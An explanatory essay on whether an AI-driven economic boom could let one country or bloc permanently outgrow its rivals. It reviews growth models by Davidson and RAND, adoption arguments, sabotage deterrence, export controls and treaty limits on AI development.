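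Beckley argues in *The Peril of Peaking Powers* that the most dangerous countries of the past 150 years were those that grew fast for a long time and then slowed down. They had gained the means to challenge other states during the boom, and the slowdown gave them a reason to do it soon. In an interview with Tufts Now (2026), he said that economic and demographic decline might push Russia and China to act before they became too weak.

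An AI boom could create new cases of this kind. If AI's benefits are mostly a one-time gain, the boom would end after about a decade. Governments that had expanded their armed forces and promised voters continued fast growth would then face the slowdown at about the same time as their rivals.

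## Could the leading AI country outgrow its rivals?

The leading AI country could outgrow the rest of the world only if AI raised its growth far above 5 percent a year and other countries could not quickly copy its technology. If it grew at 3 to 5 percent, rivals would have decades to respond to the widening gap. They might act much sooner, because governments respond to what they expect AI to do and to its military uses, which could arrive before any economic boom.

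### Growth that speeds up with size

In 2025, Forethought, a research group that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI, published Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* The paper considers whether one country could use AI to dominate the world through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international rule. People who worry about such dominance usually imagine a military route.

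If all countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. They do change if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, which could happen once AI and robots did all the work and higher output paid for more of them. Davidson represents this with

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where $Y_0$ is output at the start, $t$ is time and $k$ is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is $k$ times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

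Suppose two countries neither trade nor share technology, and one starts out 25 percent larger. If the larger one grows by 5 percent a year at first, the smaller one grows by 4 percent.

| Year | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate | Leader's output relative to follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 4% | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10% | 7% | 1.5 |
| 15 | 20% | 10% | 2.0 |
| 18 | 50% | 14% | 3.5 |
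| 19 | 100% | 17% | 6.0 |

The lead barely widens in the first ten years. Nearly all of the widening comes at the end, when the leader's output doubles in less than two years. Like other models of explosive growth, the equation reaches a singularity, here in year 20.

Davidson concludes that output would have to double every couple of years, or grow roughly 40 percent a year, for one country to end up with nearly everything. He thinks much faster doubling may eventually be possible, but notes that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

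### Trade and copying

The example assumes that the two countries don't trade. Countries that trade can draw on each other's output, so the relevant size is that of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

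Davidson thinks AI could let the United States outgrow its rivals. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. America's share, now 25 percent, can't rise that much, but if its output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, it would produce 73 percent of the total. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

Breaking off trade would be expensive because no country makes everything it needs. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI institute. In one of Davidson's illustrations, a sudden break cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. He argues that a government might accept this, since an economy that doubled every year would recover in less than two years. That argument works only once growth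 is explosive, because recovery at 5 percent a year would take more than 22 years.

The objection that Davidson himself finds convincing is that other countries can copy the leader. The leader has to invent each new technology, while others can buy, steal or reverse-engineer it. Japan and China both grew fast this way. The leader's companies would also help the technology spread. American AI companies would have plenty of mental labour to sell, but much of the world's machinery and manual labour would be elsewhere. They would therefore compete to sell their services to, say, German factories, which would build new robots in Germany and keep part of the profit.

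Davidson thinks the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. The American government would have to ban very profitable exports, which would make the country poorer in the short run. He thinks the most likely version is a coalition of the United States and its allies that extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

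The members of such a coalition would also have to trust one another. If countries with 51 percent of the world economy can outgrow the other 49 percent, members with 26 of those 51 percentage points can later outgrow the members with the remaining 25. A shared ideology might hold the coalition together. A single country would not have this problem because its government could stop part of the country from breaking away.

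An economic lead that would otherwise fade could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so whoever captured the rest would dwarf every economy that relied on Earth alone. But a country with 60 percent of world output might be able to claim only 60 percent of these resources, which would preserve its lead without increasing it.

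### RAND's model of a permanent lead

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study from the American policy research institute RAND, Sytsma (2026) simulates two blocs, a leader and a follower, to find out when a temporary lead in AI compounds until the follower can no longer catch up.

The model tracks four gaps between the blocs: the quality of their technology ($\Delta x$), how widely they use AI ($\Delta z$), their AI hardware ($\Delta h$) and their ordinary capital ($\Delta\kappa$). Together these determine the gap in income per person:

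$$\Delta y = \alpha\,\Delta\kappa + (1-\alpha)(\Delta x + \Delta z)$$

All the gaps are in logarithms, and $\alpha$ is capital's share of income. Once the leader's head start is over, and if hardware is plentiful, the gaps in technology and use change according to

$$\frac{d\,\Delta x}{dt} = \lambda_x\,\Delta x + \beta\,\Delta z, \qquad \frac{d\,\Delta z}{dt} = \rho\,\Delta x + \lambda_z\,\Delta z$$

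Better AI leads to wider use, with strength $\rho$, and wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI, with strength $\beta$. The follower gradually catches up in using AI, which weakens this feedback and makes $\lambda_z$ negative. The sign of $\lambda_x$ is uncertain. It is negative if copying closes the technology gap and positive if better AI speeds up its own improvement by enough to outweigh copying.

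A lead can become permanent in three ways:

- **Self-improving AI.** If $\lambda_x$ is positive, the technology gap widens by itself.
- **A deployment flywheel.** Even if rivals copy the technology, the lead grows when $\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$. If each gap would otherwise close by 20 percent a year, the right-hand side is 0.04, so the lead grows if $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both above 0.2.
- **Reinvestment in hardware.** When a shortage of hardware limits how much AI each bloc can use, the richer bloc can buy more of it. If capital adjusts quickly, the lead grows when $\beta\mu > \lambda_x(\lambda_h + \mu)$, where $\mu$ measures how strongly income feeds into hardware and $\lambda_h$ how fast a hardware lead fades.

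Sytsma ties $\mu$ to the share of GDP that goes into AI infrastructure. If $\beta$ is 0.2 and the technology and hardware gaps would otherwise close by 15 percent a year, a lead shrinks when that share is 5 percent and grows when it is 8 percent.

The model has four cases, depending on whether hardware is scarce and how fast investment responds.

| | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
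| Capital adjusts quickly | Technology and use reinforce each other, and incomes diverge at once | Scarcity slows the leader, but its higher income buys more hardware |
| Capital adjusts slowly | The same feedback decides the outcome, but incomes diverge later | Income, hardware, use and technology reinforce one another with delays |

Slow investment therefore mostly delays a permanent lead. Scarce hardware can even protect the leader, because the follower has less money to expand its own supply.

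### How often leads became permanent

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times over 20 simulated years, with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and most other settings drawn at random from wide ranges. The lead faded in 21 percent of runs. In 51 percent, the leader's income grew to at least 100 times the follower's. In the remaining 28 percent, the lead kept growing, but the leader's income was on average only about 30 percent higher after 20 years.

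Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 involved self-improving AI. Reinvestment in hardware accounted for 80 and the deployment flywheel for 2. The gap took about ten years on average to reach that size with self-improving AI, and longer without it. A longer head start hardly affected whether a lead faded, but it made extreme outcomes more common. When capital adjusted quickly, their share rose from 46 percent with a three-month head start to 62 percent with a two-year head start.

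These percentages depend heavily on the ranges that Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. The model draws $\lambda_x$ evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so AI is self-improving in about five-eighths of the runs. Nearly 80 percent of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the others. The result therefore depends mostly on whether AI progress feeds on itself faster than rivals can copy it. Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback loop in AI research was still too weak to be explosive in September 2026, so the 5 percent figure is more relevant for now.

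The head starts are also very large. In the middle of the ranges, the leader pulls ahead by 65 percent a year in the quality of its technology and by another 65 percent a year in its use of AI. If capital kept up, these two gains alone would make the leader's income about seven times the follower's after two years.

The most important assumption is that AI can fully replace human labour. Sytsma also examines imperfect substitution and finds that a permanent lead remains possible. But the formula used for that case behaves as described only if the elasticity of substitution between people and AI is above one. If it is below one, as between tasks in Jones and Tonetti's weak-links model, adding more AI eventually raises output by almost nothing. Sytsma's model also leaves out accidents with AI, new alliances and most trade, and it keeps the strength of each feedback constant for 20 years.

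### When the follower could still act

Sytsma then tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains to slow research and hardware expansion. Under "ecosystem containment", it uses standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy, from its weakest to its strongest version, prevented a hundredfold gap.

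| | With self-improving AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 3–12% | 30–93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Under 1% | 10–19% |

Acting earlier helped, especially against self-improving AI. In that case, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the extreme outcomes if it began early enough. Sytsma concludes that acting early may matter more than acting forcefully. The figures without self-improving AI are rough because they come from only about 80 runs.

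It is also hard to see how a bloc with a fifth of its rival's income per person could impose full-stack denial, unless it controlled something the leader needed and could not replace. Taiwan's chip factories are an obvious candidate, and a fight for control of them is one way an economic contest could turn into a military one.

### A second Great Divergence?

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the Trump administration's Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI could cause a second divergence between countries, like the one in which industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world.

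Their evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. They set aside AI that could do everything people can, which is the case that matters most to Davidson and Sytsma. The estimates they collect for more limited AI's total effect on GDP range from 1 to 45 percent, mostly over ten years. A mid-range estimate of 7 percent over ten years is about 0.7 points a year. Even if only one country received that gain, its GDP would end up just 7 percent higher than it would have been, a much smaller change than the Industrial Revolution brought.

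They also calculate that AI investment raised American GDP at an annual rate of 1.3 percent in early 2025, and suggest that this rules out the lowest estimates. But those estimates are of the productivity gains from using AI, so figures for data-centre spending cannot confirm or refute them. Furman, who subtracts imports, also estimates a much smaller effect from the investment.

The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) updates a comparison of countries and ranks the United States first on most measures, China second and the European Union third. American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 and Chinese companies $9 billion, although China's public sector was expected to spend about $56 billion on AI in 2025. From 2013 to 2024, private investment totalled more than $470 billion in the United States and roughly $50 billion in the EU.

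America's lead is largest in chips. About 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The Federal Reserve (2026) cautions that counts of Chinese computing systems are lower bounds, because China discloses little about them.

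So far this advantage has not produced a comparable lead in the models. The best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). That supports Davidson's point about copying. It also suggests that a country with far fewer chips can stay close to the frontier, at least while its rivals publish or sell so much of what they make.

The United States does worse in adoption. In the second quarter of 2026, 33 percent of working-age Americans used AI, according to Microsoft figures in IT之家's Chinese technology news report *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). That put the country 21st, far behind the United Arab Emirates at 70 percent and Singapore at 64 percent. France, Ireland and Norway were close to 50 percent. Earlier Microsoft data, reported in Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language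 Gaps Persist* (2026), put adoption at 26 percent in the United States and 15 percent in China.

These rankings are weak evidence about productivity. Microsoft counts anyone who has used a generative AI product, for work or for fun. Surveys of workers, by contrast, find more use in America than in Europe. Microsoft's coverage is also limited in parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026).

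### Invention or adoption

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that adoption matters more than invention. In his account, countries have gained economic leadership more by spreading general-purpose technologies through many industries than by dominating a new industry.

In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, the most scientific industry of the time. But the United States became the leading economic power, which Ding attributes to how widely American manufacturers adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts. They could do this because the country trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. A century later, Japan led in consumer electronics and important parts of the chip industry, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It never did, Ding argues, because American firms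 across the economy made better use of computers.

If AI follows this pattern, a lead of a few months in the best model matters little. The advantage will go to the country whose hospitals, builders and small firms learn to use AI well, which will take decades. The evidence from electricity fits this view, as do current surveys in which most firms have AI but few have gained much from it. Ding has also argued that China is worse at spreading new technology through its economy than its research output suggests, so it may gain less from catching up in AI models than Americans fear.

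The main doubt about Ding's argument is whether AI will need so many skilled people to spread it. Sufficiently capable AI could plan its own introduction, write the software and train the staff, which electric motors could not do. Adoption would then follow invention much more closely, and Ding's historical cases would be a poor guide. Sytsma's model is partly compatible with Ding's argument, since wide use of AI helps sustain a lead. But Ding expects the advantages of adoption to build slowly, which gives other countries time to copy good practice.

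### Would growth of 3 to 5 percent be enough?

Growth in Clark's range could not produce this kind of dominance by itself. If two economies start out equal, one has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the other to become 100 times as large in 20 years. If one grew by 5 percent a year and the other by 2, reaching that gap would take about 160 years. Reaching the fivefold gap at which Sytsma's follower starts to act would take more than 50 years.

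A slow version is possible, though. In the runs where the lead kept growing without becoming extreme, an income gap of 30 percent after 20 years amounts to about 1.3 points of extra growth a year. AI would have to add the same amount for American growth to reach 3 percent. If the United States gained this much and its rivals gained nothing, it could build a lead that they never reversed. But they would have decades to change course, and they would probably gain something from a technology that they can buy or copy.

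Growth of 5 percent could also come before even faster growth, as in the example of the two economies. A rival that saw the leader's growth rise from 5 to 10 percent over a decade could not tell from GDP alone whether it would keep rising.

Governments may act before they know whether the leading AI country will outgrow its rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI far more capable than people could raise growth to 30 percent a year or more, and that a lead of one to three years could be militarily decisive. If two equal economies grew by 30 and 2 percent a year, the leader's would be 1.6 times as large as its rival's after two years and 2.1 times after three. That is a large advantage, but GDP alone would not make the lead decisive, since states have survived against rivals with larger economic advantages.

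A decisive lead would therefore have to come from better weapons, cyberattacks or military planning, so a rival that took Aschenbrenner's argument seriously would have reason to act before any boom appeared in the data.

### Deterring AI projects with sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using that fear to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that no major state would let a rival gain enough power from AI to dominate it, and that each could sabotage the other's project. A state might begin with spying and covert interference, then move to cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will start a nuclear war that would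 destroy both.

Critics doubt that the comparison holds. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually and partly in secret, so a government might strike too late or at a project that posed no threat. Destroying a data centre also wouldn't erase the researchers' knowledge or any copies of the model stored elsewhere. And an attack on another great power's territory could start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND are among those who doubt that the arrangement would be stable.

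Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest reducing these risks by agreeing on clear escalation steps, building data centres away from cities and allowing inspections. Those measures would help, but the threat of sabotage would still be useless against ordinary growth. If AI adds a percentage point a year to growth by helping millions of office workers, there is no single project to sabotage, and no government would risk war to stop it.

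### Export controls

The United States already restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues for keeping these controls. If the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

Export controls only partly restrict China's access to chips, however. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total computing power. Chinese companies can also generally rent chips abroad legally. Smuggling is less useful for building a domestic chip industry. Huawei lacks advanced memory, and Epoch AI calculates that even if it smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of that memory in 2028, it would produce only about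 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

Whether controls make war less likely depends on which side fears decline. If Americans worry that China will overtake them, slowing China gives them less reason to go to war. But if China already expects to fall behind, controls worsen its prospects and give it more reason to go to war soon. Davidson also thinks a country trying to outgrow the world would have to do what these controls do, so China might see them as such an attempt even if Washington only wanted to limit military uses.

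American policy is inconsistent on this point. The Trump administration wants global dominance through technology exports, according to the Council of Economic Advisers, but those exports help other countries keep up.

### Sharing the gains

A leader could make its growth less threatening by sharing some of the benefit with other countries, for example through cheap access to its AI or a share of the revenue. But the commitment problem arises again, because the leader could later stop sharing.

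Sharing productive assets is more credible than promising money, because the leader can't easily take back data centres and robot factories that AI companies have built in other countries. Markets might do some of this without a treaty, as in Davidson's example of the German factories. But robot factories can also make weapons, so a more credible gift also does more to strengthen a potential enemy. Sharing is therefore easier with allies, although they were already less likely to start a war.

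### Agreed limits on pace

Governments could instead agree to limit how fast they develop more capable AI. This would most directly address the fear of a sudden shift in power, because a slower shift is easier to bargain over. There is a precedent in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy capped their battleship fleets. The caps held until Japan withdrew in the mid-1930s, though navies built more cruisers in the meantime.

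AI is harder to count than battleships. One company makes almost all the leading chips, which helps, but some are smuggled, and governments could quickly lose track of them. Epoch AI's estimates for China range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents, and a treaty could hardly work with that much uncertainty. Better algorithms also let the same chips do more, so a cap on hardware would become looser every year unless governments kept tightening it.

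Slowing AI development would slow economic growth less, because firms could still adopt existing models if governments stopped companies from training more capable ones. Epoch AI finds that much of the world's AI computing power is not used by the leading developers, so limits on their training runs would leave most of it available. Anthropic's estimate of 1.0 to 1.2 extra percentage points of growth a year assumes no improvement in AI, and if Ding is right, adoption could take decades anyway. But once firms had adopted the existing models, growth would fall back, so a long freeze would make it much harder to reach 3 percent in 2035.

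Other policies would have nearly the opposite effect. If a government banned AI from law, medicine and teaching, it would lose much of the growth from AI while research on new models continued. A weak economy also wouldn't stop a state from building dangerous AI. The Soviet Union kept one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals through years of economic stagnation by giving its armed forces a larger share of its output.
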